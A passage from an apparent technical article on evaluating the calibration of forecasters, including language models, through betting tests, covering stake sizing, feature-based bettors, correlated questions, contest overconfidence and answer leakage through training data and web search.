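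0.7 × ln 0.875 + 0.3 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.0282.

Reaching 20 requires a total log gain of ln 20 ≈ 3.00, which takes about 106 questions. The true average is slightly higher because the capital usually overshoots 20.

If the events happen 78% of the time, the factors are 0.975 and 1.1, and the average gain is only 0.00122. Reaching 20 takes about 2,450 questions. The error is a fifth as large, but the bettor needs 23 times as many questions, since the number grows roughly with the inverse square of the error. Errors near certainty are easier to expose. If the model's forecast is 0.99 and the true frequency is 0.97, the error is again 0.02, but about 228 questions are enough.

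A cleverer test could not do much better. In *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove a lower bound for independent observations from a fixed distribution. Any test that has a false alarm rate of at most α and is certain to reject a false hypothesis eventually needs, on average, at least ln(1/α)/g observations, where g is the informed bettor's average log gain per observation. For the model that forecasts 0.8 when the true probability is 0.7, this is again 106 questions. Raising the threshold from 20 to 100 increases the number only to about 163.

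### What a pass on a small sample is worth

After 100 questions, the bettor who knows that the true frequency is 0.7 has a capital of 20 or more only about 45% of the time. An evaluator who looks only at the end would therefore pass this model more often than not, although every price is 0.1 too high. Checking after every question makes the evaluator more likely to catch the model, but the model still has a good chance of passing. If the true frequency is 0.78, the model would almost always pass, because the bettor would need 46 of the 100 events to fail and on average only 22 do.

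Shafer proposes publishing a bet's result with its "implied target", the capital the bettor could hope for if the rival forecast were right. The target is calculated from the average log gain. For 100 questions, it is about 16.7 if the rival probability is 0.7 and 1.13 if it is 0.78. In the second case, the test had almost no chance of revealing anything, so passing it is not evidence that the forecaster is good.

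Low capital may only mean that the bettor bet badly or, in an extreme example from Chugg and colleagues, never bet at all. But a loss can be informative if the bettor backed a specific, plausible rival to the model's price. Suppose the model's price of 0.8 is correct. A bettor who backs 0.7 will typically have 1/20 of their starting capital left after about 116 questions. On the same outcomes, a bettor who trusted 0.8 and bet against a forecaster who always said 0.7 would have 20 times their starting capital, which is enough to refute 0.7 by the usual standard.

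Refuting 0.78 in the same way takes about 2,510 questions. So a pass on a few hundred questions can give good grounds for ruling out a constant error of 0.1, but not one of 0.02. A pass on 20 questions normally rules out neither. With 20 questions, the implied target for exposing an error of 0.1 is only about 1.8.

### Sizing stakes when the true frequency is unknown

The bettor in these examples sizes its bets using the true frequency, which maximises the average growth of log capital. John Kelly made the case for this goal in 1956, and gamblers call such bets Kelly bets. If the price is 0.8 and the true frequency is 0.7, a bettor who instead maximises average capital sells the maximum of five tickets per unit of capital. This multiplies the capital by 5 if the event doesn't happen and loses all of it if the event does. The average capital grows by 50% per question, compared with 6% for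 the Kelly bettor, but the chance of having any capital left after ten such questions is about six in a million.

A bettor who overcorrects a forecast even moderately can lose money and so fail to expose a real error. If the forecast is 0.8 and the true frequency is 0.78, a bettor who stakes as if the probability were 0.7 is right that the forecast is too high, but loses about 0.015 in log capital per question. After 200 questions, this bettor typically has only 5% of the starting capital left. In a real test nobody knows the true frequency, so the bettor needs a strategy that doesn't depend on one guess.

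A bettor can divide the capital among several accounts, each with its own stakes, and never move money between them. The total is the capital of a single permitted strategy, so Ville's inequality still applies. With ten equal accounts, the total reaches 20 times the starting capital by the time the best account has grown 200-fold. If one account stakes on the true frequency of 0.7, this takes about 188 questions, compared with 106 if all the capital is staked that way. The bettor can't pick the best account afterwards and report its growth as if it had held all the money.

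Such mixtures can combine many stakes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) averages over 1,001 equally spaced stakes. Shafer and Vovk use infinitely many accounts, some betting that prices are too low and others that they are too high, with ever smaller fractions of the capital at stake. They prove that this strategy makes the bettor infinitely rich unless the average difference between outcomes and prices shrinks to zero.

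The other method is to learn from past rounds. After k successes in n questions, the bettor might stake on a rival probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. This produces the same final capital as spreading the initial capital evenly over accounts for every rival probability between 0 and 1. The table shows roughly how many questions each bettor needs to reach a capital of 20 against a constant price of 0.8, if the observed frequency matches the true one.

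| True frequency | Bettor who knows the frequency | Bettor who learns it by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 29 | 45 |
| 0.70 | 106 | 195 |
| 0.78 | 2,450 | 6,000 |

After 100 questions with 70 successes, the informed bettor has 16.7 and the learner only 1.9. Some disadvantage is unavoidable. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if a test must eventually catch errors of any size, then for some small errors it needs more questions than the informed bettor. The ratio between the two grows as the errors shrink, though only as slowly as the logarithm of a logarithm.

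Much of the learner's loss comes from early mistakes. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.5 before the first question, so a bettor facing a price of 0.8 loses 37.5% of its capital if the event happens. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) avoids unstable early estimates by setting the first ten e-values to 1, so the bettor watches ten rounds without betting. A bettor can also learn from older data. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses past results to predict which questions a model will answer correctly, and chooses stakes to maximise expected log growth under those predictions.

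A bettor should also never stake everything, because a bettor with no capital left can't profit from later forecasts, however bad they are. The study of language model annotations limits each bet to 90% of a safe maximum for this reason.

A bettor who learns only the overall frequency will miss errors that cancel out, such as prices that are too high for elections and too low for sports. A bettor must be able to use features of the questions, such as their topic, to catch those errors.

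### From low probability to refutation

Ville's inequality limits how often a bettor will get rich if the forecasts are right. Concluding that the forecasts are wrong when a bettor does get rich requires a further principle. Shafer traces this principle to Jacob Bernoulli, who argued in 1713 that people can treat a very high probability as a practical certainty. Augustin Cournot went further in 1843, arguing that probability theory has implications for the world only by ruling out events of vanishingly small probability. Cournot's principle, as it is now known, holds that a specific event of very small probability, chosen in advance, will not happen. The betting form of the principle holds that a strategy that avoids bankruptcy will not multiply the bettor's capital by a large factor.

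An improbable outcome counts against a forecaster only if it was singled out in advance. If a forecaster prices 100 events at 0.5 and treats them as independent, every possible sequence of outcomes has a probability of about one in 10³⁰, so an extremely improbable sequence is bound to happen. A bettor singles out outcomes by betting on them. Shafer argues that the bettor doesn't need a complete plan and may even improvise, as long as each bet comes before its outcome.

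The principle has had many critics. The English logician John Venn called it a common mistake to assume that very unlikely things never happen, and the mathematician Emanuel Czuber made the same objection. The German philosopher Johannes von Kries accepted Bernoulli's theorem but thought it showed only that a large departure from the expected frequency is as unlikely as, say, some long run of successes. De Finetti agreed that people should act as if very improbable events won't happen, but he regarded this as part of what it means to assign a low probability. For him, the principle was therefore a tautology and could not connect probabilities to the world.

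Venn and Czuber are right that a bettor can reach 20 by luck. Shafer distinguishes two answers from supporters of the principle. The strong form is that the improbable event will not happen on this particular occasion, and the weak form is only that such events are rare in repeated trials. The weak form is enough to justify a testing policy, because an evaluator who always uses a threshold of 20 will wrongly reject at most 5% of flawless forecasters on average. To conclude that a particular model is at fault, the evaluator must also assume that the case is not a rare exception. Raising the threshold to 1,000 makes that assumption safer, but no finite threshold removes the need for it.

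De Finetti's objection matters less here, because a betting test doesn't have to settle what a language model's probabilities mean.

Greenland argues that a high score counts against the hypothesis and the background assumptions together, and doesn't show which failed. A bettor can get rich against good forecasts if someone resolved the questions wrongly or recorded them selectively, or if the bettor learned some outcomes early. Vovk likewise requires evaluators to record all observations under a protocol fixed beforehand.

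The evaluator must also account for every test. If 100 flawless models are each tested at a threshold of 20, up to five will fail on average, and reporting only those failures would wrongly suggest that the models are flawed. Raising the threshold to 2,000 keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below 5%. The informed bettor then needs about 270 questions instead of 106 to expose a model that forecasts 0.8 when the true frequency is 0.7.

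## Deciding what the bettor may know

A bettor can exploit only the errors that the available information reveals, so the choice of information determines which errors the test can find. In a simple example from *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers a series of questions and states a confidence of 0.8 in every answer. Four in five answers are right, and all the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours.

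A ticket on "this answer is correct" therefore always costs 0.80. A bettor who sees only the price gains nothing on average, because the model answers 80% of the questions correctly. A second bettor also reads the questions and notices which ones involve converting minutes and hours. The model gets all of those wrong and all the others right. The second bettor stakes everything on this pattern, which multiplies the capital by 1.25 on each ordinary question and by 5 on each conversion question, and has 20 times the starting capital after about six questions. A more cautious bettor, who puts the probability of a correct answer at 0.9 for ordinary questions and 0.3 for conversion questions, needs about nine.

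The two bettors disagree because the first tests ordinary calibration and the second tests calibration within groups of questions. A bettor who has another model's forecasts tests whether those forecasts contain information the forecaster missed.

Recalibration can't repair the error that the second bettor found. If the model had stated a confidence of 0.9, lowering it to 0.8 would improve the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16, the best score possible with a single number. The remaining 0.16 would disappear only if the model distinguished between the two kinds of question.

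### What a less informed bettor can miss

*Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a bettor's information. A forecaster is calibrated in this sense if each price equals the event's probability given everything the bettor knows before the outcome. This requirement gets stricter as the bettor's information grows, so if a bettor who knows little gets rich, the forecaster has also failed the requirement for any bettor who knows the same things and more.

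If the forecaster is calibrated relative to what the bettor knows, every strategy available to the bettor has zero expected profit, however badly the forecaster does on questions the bettor can't tell apart. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the logarithm of the bettor's capital can't grow on average.

Remembering even just the last outcome can help a bettor. Antonov and colleagues simulated events that happened at the stated frequency overall, but whose probability depended on the previous outcome. A bettor who learned only a single constant stake typically failed to reach the threshold in 1,460 rounds, or came close to failing. A bettor who also used the previous outcome reached it quickly across much of the range they tried.

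### Learning from past errors

Weather forecasters often publish a probability distribution for a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. To test these forecasts, Arnold and colleagues look up the probability that each forecast gave to values at or below the observed one. If the forecasts are calibrated, this probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the weather is often warmer than predicted, the probabilities cluster near 1.

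The bettor estimates this pattern from past forecasts and bets that it will continue. Suppose 15% of past numbers were above 0.9, where only 10% should be. The bettor can then place a bet that multiplies the capital by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5 if the next number is above 0.9, and by 0.85/0.90 ≈ 0.94 otherwise. These factors average 1 if the forecasts are calibrated. The actual tests fit a smooth curve instead of two ranges, and they hold back a small part of the capital so that one surprise cannot bankrupt the bettor.

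For forecasts one day ahead, Ville's inequality limits the false alarm rate however often the evaluator checks. In simulations with 360 forecasts, these bettors did about as well as standard tests when the evaluator rejected the forecasts as soon as the capital reached 20. An evaluator who looked only at the final capital detected fewer errors. The bettors were better than the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at detecting a spread that was too wide or too narrow, but worse at detecting forecasts that were too high or too low.

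Arnold and colleagues then tested forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rain at 22 German weather stations. The one-day wind forecasts for Schwerin were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias changed around the end of 2011. The bettor had learned the first bias, and its capital exceeded 10 million at the end of 2011. It kept betting on that bias after the change and finished with almost nothing. Over the whole period, the forecast errors looked minor.

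The study covered 198 series of forecasts (22 stations, three variables and three lead times), so some impressive results might be luck. But dividing 10 million by 198 to account for this still leaves about 50,000, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

On the island of Helgoland, the bettor gained from temperature forecasts mainly from January to June, when the forecasts were biased. They were fairly well calibrated for the rest of the year. A bettor who took the month into account could have staked more in spring and less in autumn.

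These bettors use only past errors, so they can miss a fault that is visible in the forecast itself. In one of Arnold and colleagues' examples, the forecaster knows the correct distribution but mixes it equally with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. Every forecast is centred half a unit too high or too low, yet the errors cancel so exactly that the test detects no fault. A bettor who could see the direction of each shift would profit by betting the other way.

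### Betting on features

Antonov and colleagues gave their bettors more information. They tested Chronos-2, a general-purpose model for forecasting time series, on daily sales at 1,115 Rossmann stores. The model forecast quantiles, so actual sales should be at or below its 70% quantile on 70% of days. A bet on that quantile has a fixed price of 0.70, and the forecaster sets the event rather than the price, the reverse of the usual bet. With a language model, the same method would use the model's stated probability as the price.

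Before each bet, the bettor sees features such as whether the store is running a promotion and whether it is Saturday. The bettor multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the stake, which is negative when the bettor sells. Once the outcome is known, an algorithm shifts the weights towards those that would have earned more. The weights help explain a profit. For example, a large weight on promotions suggests the forecasts are wrong on promotion days.

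To check for false alarms, the researchers first ran the bettors against the correct quantiles of 1,000 simulated series. The bettors rejected about 5% of these forecasts, as intended. In a separate simulation with low sales, the simplest version of the test rejected correct forecasts too often, because when sales are small whole numbers, there may be no number that they stay at or below exactly 70% of the time. A version with separate bets on sales "below" and "at or below" the forecast solved this.

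The bettor without features rarely reached 20 at the middle quantiles against Chronos-2's forecasts for the Rossmann stores. Bettors given information about promotions or Saturdays did so at far more stores. Chronos-2 had received every store feature that these bettors used, so their profit showed that it had failed to use that information properly. If the bettors had used information that the model hadn't received, their profit would have shown only that the model lacked it.

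Giving a bettor more features doesn't always help, because the bettor then has more weights to learn and may lose money while learning them. A bettor who watches only the most useful feature can profit sooner.

### Betting on whether a new score is better

Dey and colleagues use a bettor to decide whether a new confidence score should replace an old one. The bettor bets against the claim that the new score is no improvement. For each answer, let D be the new score's squared error minus the old score's, and let B be the largest size that D could have. The capital is multiplied by

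1 − sD/B,

where s is a fixed stake between 0 and 1. The capital grows whenever the new score does better. If the new score is no better overall, the factor averages at most 1.

The bettor divides the capital equally among five accounts, with stakes from 0.05 to 0.9. A candidate score qualifies if its capital reaches H/α, where H is the number of candidates and α is the acceptable error rate. For ten candidates and an error rate of 5%, the threshold is 200. The evaluator adopts the qualifying candidate with the lowest average error, or keeps the old score if none qualifies. The chance of adopting a score no better than the old one is then at most α.

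In the example of minutes and hours, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 raises the squared error by 0.03 when the answer is right and lowers it by 0.17 when the answer is wrong. With no other candidates, the capital would reach 20 after about 470 answers. The improvement is small, so confirming it takes far longer than the second bettor took to expose the much larger remaining error.

The researchers replayed such decisions 47,400 times on stored answers from language models. They adopted a better candidate in 42.95% of cases using the betting rule and in 15.09% using a standard method, the one-sided empirical Bernstein bound. This bound is a confidence limit calculated from the average, variance and possible range of the differences. Neither method led them to adopt a candidate that did worse on a separate set of test questions.

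| Labelled questions available | Betting rule | Standard bound |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 66.73% | 16.81% |
| 500 | 79.28% | 37.82% |
| All 47,400 cases | 42.95% | 15.09% |

The overall percentages depend on the mix of sample sizes, so they don't predict success rates elsewhere. In another set of replays, which had only 25 to 100 labelled questions and where recalibration could gain less than 0.001, the betting rule never adopted anything.

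Over 99% of the candidates that the betting rule adopted were new predictors that had access to more information than the old score did. Simple recalibrations of the old score often qualified but were seldom the best option. Dey and colleagues use a different statistical test, without betting, to look for errors that remain after adoption.

### Profit, scores and regret

Measures such as the Brier score can also be read as betting profits. For a price p, an outcome y and a rival probability q,

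(p − y)² − (q − y)² = 2(q − p)(y − p) − (q − p)².

The left side is the improvement in squared error from replacing p with q. The first term on the right is the gain from buying 2(q − p) tickets at price p, and the second is a fee. A forecaster who believes p expects the tickets to break even and so expects to keep the fee.

In *Forecast Evaluation and the Relationship of Regret and Calibration*, Derr and Williamson (2024) use imaginary gamblers to organise many measures of forecast quality. The gamblers may make only bets that the forecaster does not expect to lose money on. They do not reinvest their winnings, which are averaged over the forecasts. They may know something about the outcomes in advance, and what they know determines what their winnings measure.

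Suppose a forecaster answers 0.9 to half of the questions and 0.5 to the rest, and the events happen 80% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. The table shows what a gambler earns from the bet above when q is the best probability the gambler can give.

| What the gambler knows | What the profit measures | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| The overall frequency, 0.7 | Regret compared with the best constant forecast | 0 |
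| The frequency at each price | Calibration error, also known as swap regret | 0.01 |
| Every outcome | Brier score | 0.21 |

Regret is how much better a forecaster could have done by following some alternative rule. In the first row it is 0, because a constant forecast of 0.7 would also have scored 0.21.

The gambler's profit also depends on the permitted size of the bets. If the gambler in the second row could instead trade one full ticket on every question without a fee, the average profit would be 0.1, which is the average absolute gap between price and frequency. Both versions detect the same miscalibration, but their profits of 0.1 and 0.01 are not comparable. Derr and Williamson conclude that regret and calibration measures can in principle find faults equally well, but that their scores cannot be compared directly.

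These gamblers have the benefit of hindsight, so their profits are not evidence in the sense of Ville's inequality. A real bettor has to learn, so it has a regret too, the shortfall in its log capital compared with the best fixed strategy. Antonov and colleagues prove that if some fixed set of weights has a steady advantage, a bettor whose regret grows more slowly than that advantage accumulates is certain to reach the threshold eventually. Standard learning methods meet this condition because their regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

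### Betting one forecaster against another

A bettor can also use another model's forecasts to bet at the first model's prices. The bettor's capital is then a likelihood ratio between the two models, and its logarithm equals the difference between their total logarithmic scores.

In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, Beuoy (2026) lets both forecasters bet. Bob gives a basketball team an 80% chance of winning at home, and Alice gives it 50%. Each has $50 and uses Kelly stakes. They agree on a price of 0.65, the average of their forecasts weighted by their capital. If neither changes their forecast and the team wins, Bob ends up with $61.54 of the $100. If one of them must be right and both were equally credible beforehand, Bayes' rule also gives Bob a 61.54% chance of being right after the win.

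The two can trade again whenever their forecasts change. In Beuoy's example, they do so at the start of each quarter of the game.

| Quarter | Bob's forecast | Alice's forecast | Price | Value of Bob's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 50% | 65% | $50 |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 50% | $45 |
| Third | 50% | 80% | 66% | $45 |
| Fourth | 80% | 80% | 80% | $41 |

The team wins, and Bob and Alice have the same average Brier score, 0.145. But Bob has lost $9.45 to Alice, because each time they disagreed, Bob later moved to Alice's forecast. In simulations, Beuoy found that this kind of contest generally distinguished a correct model from an incorrect one better than average scores did.

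Oddly, though, Alice's winnings don't depend on whether the team wins the game, because all the bets are settled once she and Bob agree on 80%. The contest rewards a forecaster for anticipating where the forecasts will end up, and it doesn't penalize either forecaster for the error if both end up at the same wrong number.

### Using a rival's knowledge without its mistakes

A bettor who trusts a well-informed rival can still lose. Suppose a model gives every event a probability of 0.5. A rival gives half of the events 0.99 and the other half 0.01, but the first group happens 80% of the time and the second 20%. The rival's forecasts are much more informative than the model's but far too confident. A bettor who uses the rival's probabilities to set stakes typically loses about a fifth of the capital per question. A bettor who knows that 0.99 really means 0.8 and 0.01 really means 0.2 reaches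 20 times the starting capital after about 16 questions.

A forecaster can use the same trick. Foster and Hart's "calibeating" means achieving a Brier score at least as good as a rival's would be after perfect recalibration. One simple method is to forecast how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the rival gave the same forecast as it gives now. In the example, the rival's Brier score is about 0.196, and the score of the corrected forecasts approaches 0.16.

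In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) ask whether such guarantees depend on the choice of score. Calibration carries over from the Brier score to every bounded proper scoring rule, but calibeating doesn't. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which matches or beats the other on the Brier score but loses on another proper score. Their results don't cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded and determines how fast a Kelly bettor's capital grows.

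The choice of score matters because people use forecasts to make different decisions. Dey and colleagues considered a system that accepts an answer without review only if its confidence is at least 0.9. Adapting one model's scores lowered the highest confidence from 0.900015 to 0.899516, which hardly affects the Brier score, but the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero.

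Foster and Hart prove that calibration is equivalent to having no regret in any decision with bounded stakes. For example, a person might take an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 30%. If the forecasts are calibrated, this person could not have done better in the long run by consistently responding differently to some forecasts. A better-informed forecaster might still improve the person's decisions, because calibrated forecasts can leave out useful information.

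Foster and Hart group occasions by the pair of forecasts made, the forecaster's and a rival's, and require the forecaster to be calibrated within each group. They call this complete calibeating. It holds for every bounded proper score, and it means a decision-maker who has the forecaster's probabilities can ignore the rival's. In a betting test, the corresponding bettor sees both forecasts before every bet and learns how often the event happens after each pair.

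### A procedure for choosing bettors

Evaluators who search the outcomes for a profitable pattern will nearly always find one, so they have to choose the bettors before seeing the outcomes. The following procedure combines the methods above.

1. List the failures that would matter to the forecaster's users, and assign a bettor to each. A reasonable set includes a bettor who sees only the price and past outcomes, several specialists who each watch one feature (such as the topic or how far ahead the event lies), a bettor who sees all the features, and one who sees a rival model's forecasts.
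2. Before any outcome is known, write down what each bettor sees, how it sets its stakes and how it learns. The stakes may change during the test, but the rule for changing them may not. Note which information the forecaster also had, because this affects what a profit means.
3. Divide a starting capital of 1 among the bettors, and reject the forecaster if the total reaches 20. The evaluator can give the most plausible bettors larger shares.
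4. Keep some of the bettors secret until the test is over. A developer who knows that a bettor will look at elections and sports can correct the forecasts on those topics and leave the others alone. Depositing a sealed description with a third party lets the evaluator prove later that the secret bettors were not invented after the fact.

Splitting the capital among several bettors adds surprisingly few questions. With 18 equal shares, as Antonov and colleagues used for the Rossmann stores, a single successful bettor must grow its share 360-fold. In the example of minutes and hours, the second bettor then needs about 12 questions instead of six.

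When the total reaches 20, the evaluator can conclude that the forecaster has failed at least one of the bettors' tests, but not which one. To identify the feature responsible, with the same 5% limit on the chance of wrongly naming any feature, the evaluator can require the share of the bettor testing that feature to grow 360-fold. If several bettors profit, the total may reach 20 before any one share grows that much, so the evaluator may be able to reject the forecaster before identifying where it goes wrong.

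## Overlapping questions, leaked answers and wrong resolutions

Ville's inequality applies to a game played one question at a time, in which nobody knows the outcomes beforehand and every outcome is recorded correctly. Real forecasting questions rarely meet these conditions, and the violations can make a good forecaster fail or a bad one pass.

### Fifty questions and one hidden coin

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of questions that share a hidden cause. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. Every event in the set has a probability of 2/3 if the coin landed heads and 1/3 if it landed tails. A forecaster who can't see the coin should price each event at 1/2. In practice, an election can be the shared cause for dozens of questions about next year's policies.

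Suppose there are 50 such questions and the forecaster prices them all before any of them resolves. A bettor backs a rival probability of 2/3 every time, so each event that happens multiplies the capital by 4/3, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 2/3. If the coin landed heads, the average factor is (2/3)(4/3) + (1/3)(2/3) = 10/9. If it landed tails, the average factor is 8/9. An evaluator who multiplies all 50 factors therefore gets an expected final capital of

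½ × (10/9)⁵⁰ + ½ × (8/9)⁵⁰ ≈ 97.

The bettor's average final capital should be 1, because every price is right. The capital ends at 20 or more in about 24% of cases, when the guaranteed maximum is 5%. If the bettor splits the capital between backing 2/3 and backing 1/3, the figure rises to 37%.

It is a mistake to multiply the returns on questions that are all open at once. Multiplying treats the winnings from the first question as the stake on the second, but the bettor hasn't received those winnings yet, so nobody with a capital of 1 could have placed these bets.

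### Averaging the bets

A bettor can divide the capital into 50 equal parts and bet one part on each question. The final capital is then the average of the 50 results. Each result has an expected value of 1 if its price is right, so their average does too, however closely the questions are related. Ramdas and Wang prove that no rule that treats all the e-values alike can usefully improve on the average without knowing how they depend on one another. Whenever such a rule gives a result above 1, the average is at least as large.

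But averaging makes the test much weaker. In the example, each part ends at 4/3 or 2/3 of its starting value, so the total can't exceed 4/3. Even a bettor who stakes every part in full can at most double the capital, because the tickets cost 0.50 and pay 1. So a single batch of questions priced at 0.5 can't produce a capital of 20, however bad the prices are.

Running several batches in succession recovers some of the lost power. The evaluator averages the bettor's growth factors within each batch and multiplies the averages across batches, provided that each batch resolves before the bettor bets on the next. Suppose a forecaster always answers 0.5, while the events are independent and happen two thirds of the time. If the questions resolve one by one, an informed bettor reaches 20 times the starting capital after about 53 questions. If the bettor instead divides its capital equally among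 the questions in each batch of 50 and stakes every part in full, each batch multiplies the capital by about 4/3, so reaching the same level takes about 11 batches, or 550 questions.

The evaluator can also multiply across groups of questions that are independent of each other, but such groups are hard to find. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) sorts 802,863 markets on the prediction site Polymarket into 391,955 events, with all the markets on one football match, for example, counted as one event. That grouping removes the obvious links, but one election or pandemic could still affect thousands of separate events.

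Different models can also make large errors on the same questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On the more recent questions, the models' squared errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62. If all six models fail a test on the same questions, their failures are much weaker evidence than six independent findings would be.

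### Forecasts that overlap in time

A forecaster who predicts inflation twelve months ahead, every month, always has about twelve forecasts open, and a single oil shock can make them all inaccurate. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* uses a method from Arnold and colleagues that is equivalent to dividing the bets among twelve bettors. One bets only on forecasts made in January, another only on those made in February, and so on. Each bettor's previous question resolves before its next bet, so each can multiply the returns from its successive bets, and the average of the twelve bettors' capital is a valid e-value.

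The evaluator still can't reject the forecaster as soon as this average reaches 20, because Ville's inequality applies to each bettor separately, not to the average. One valid procedure is to decide to stop, wait another eleven months, and use the average at that point. The other is to average each bettor's highest capital so far and raise the threshold by a factor of e × ln(12), from 20 to about 135.

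### When the forecaster should have learnt

Now suppose the 50 events resolve one by one, and the forecaster sees each outcome before pricing the next event. After one success, the probability that the coin landed heads rises to 2/3, and the right price for the second event is 5/9. If the first three events all succeed, the right price for the fourth is about 0.63. A forecaster who keeps answering 1/2 is ignoring evidence, so the bettor's profit is now a sign of error. If the forecaster updates correctly, a bettor who always bets as if the probability were 2/3 can never more than double their starting money, because the forecaster gives every sequence of outcomes at least half the probability that the bettor gives it.

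The same capital of 97 can be a false alarm or a deserved rejection, depending on what information was available to the forecaster when it stated its prices. A language model that answers each question in a fresh session has no access to earlier outcomes unless the prompt or a search tool supplies them. The bettor must also bet when the forecaster states the price. If a model prices all 50 questions in January and the bettor waits for the first results before betting on the rest, the profit comes from prices that are out of date, even if they were good in January.

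### Why contests reward overconfidence

Paleka and colleagues use the hidden coin to show a problem with ranking forecasters by score. The table gives the expected logarithmic score per question, where higher is better.

| Forecaster | Coin landed heads | Coin landed tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

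The honest forecaster has the best average score, but whichever way the coin lands, one of the two gamblers is expected to beat it. In a contest of 50 questions, the honest forecaster finishes first about one time in eight. On a leaderboard with many models, the winner is likely to be one that guessed confidently about a shared cause and happened to be right.

The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, quoted by Paleka and colleagues, exploited this by choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. There is no evidence in their paper that language models do the same on purpose, but selecting the top model would favour overconfidence either way. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, changing the forecast dates as well as the outcome dates, so that a given election is uncertain in only one period. A valid betting test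 with a fixed threshold avoids the problem, because an honest forecaster passes at least 95% of the time whatever its rivals do.

### Answers leaked through training data

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so evaluators often run backtests, in which they ask a model about past events as if they had not happened yet. If the model's training data included the outcome, its price comes partly from memory.

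*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats a leak as pulling the honest price part of the way towards the outcome. If the honest price of an event is 0.6 and the event happens, a leak that pulls the price halfway raises it to 0.8 and cuts the squared error by three quarters, from 0.16 to 0.04.

Such a leak can improve the Brier score and still let a bettor profit. Suppose the honest price is always 0.5 and the leak again moves it halfway to the outcome, so the model prices events that happened at 0.75 and the others at 0.25. The Brier score falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, which looks excellent. But a bettor who always stakes everything on events priced at 0.75 and against those priced at 0.25 wins every bet, and has more than 20 times the starting money after 11 questions. A complete leak produces prices of 0 and 1, which leave the bettor nothing to win.

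Partial leaks might therefore show up as underconfidence. Zhang and Stadie tried a statistic that equals the average profit of a bettor who buys more tickets the higher the price. In models with deliberately planted leaks, the statistic was negative in every case, because the models' ordinary overconfidence outweighed the underconfidence from the leaks. It worked only after they corrected for overconfidence and compared the model with a clean copy.

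The usual check for leaks compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions. Models know more about the world close to their cutoff, and this legitimate advantage produces the same pattern in scores as a leak.

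Measuring a leak requires an outside baseline, such as a comparable model that cannot have seen the answers. To test this approach, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. A single document that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 such documents improved it by 0.063.

They then compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time. GPT-5.5's advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, which suggests that it had seen some of the answers from before that date. A separate comparison of four models, including GPT-5.5, with models from other developers showed no significant drop at any of the four models' cutoffs, but it could easily have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11.

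Telling a model to ignore what it learned after the pretended date fails, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge came later. *TEMPO* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to ignore later knowledge, which reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

Questions that resolve after a model's release are safer than those that resolve only after its stated cutoff, as long as its weights don't change. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 could describe a mid-November meeting when the prompt mentioned a later cutoff, although the model might have guessed the date from earlier reports. Evaluators who test several models also need questions that resolve after the latest cutoff among them. In the study of 3,000 Polymarket questions, Li and colleagues treated questions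 resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards as unseen by all the models, but they listed later cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, including one of January 2026.

### Answers leaked through search

A model that can search the web may find the answer even if its training data don't contain it. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues took about 390 resolved Metaculus questions and searched for pages published before each question opened.

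| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| contained a major clue from after the cutoff | 71% | 81% |
| directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some sites had updated old pages, and others displayed the wrong date. One article from 2016 had a sidebar that mentioned a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. A page can also leak an answer by omission, such as when a timeline of conflict between two countries runs to 2025 and lists no war.

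On 93 questions for which Google had returned a page containing the answer or strong clues to it, the model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.108 when given such pages. When given pages without leaks, it scored 0.242, hardly better than always answering 0.5. Leaks would have a smaller effect on a typical set of questions, since these 93 were chosen for having them.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching only saved copies of pages from before the cutoff. A present-day search engine can still leak information through the way it ranks those pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute.

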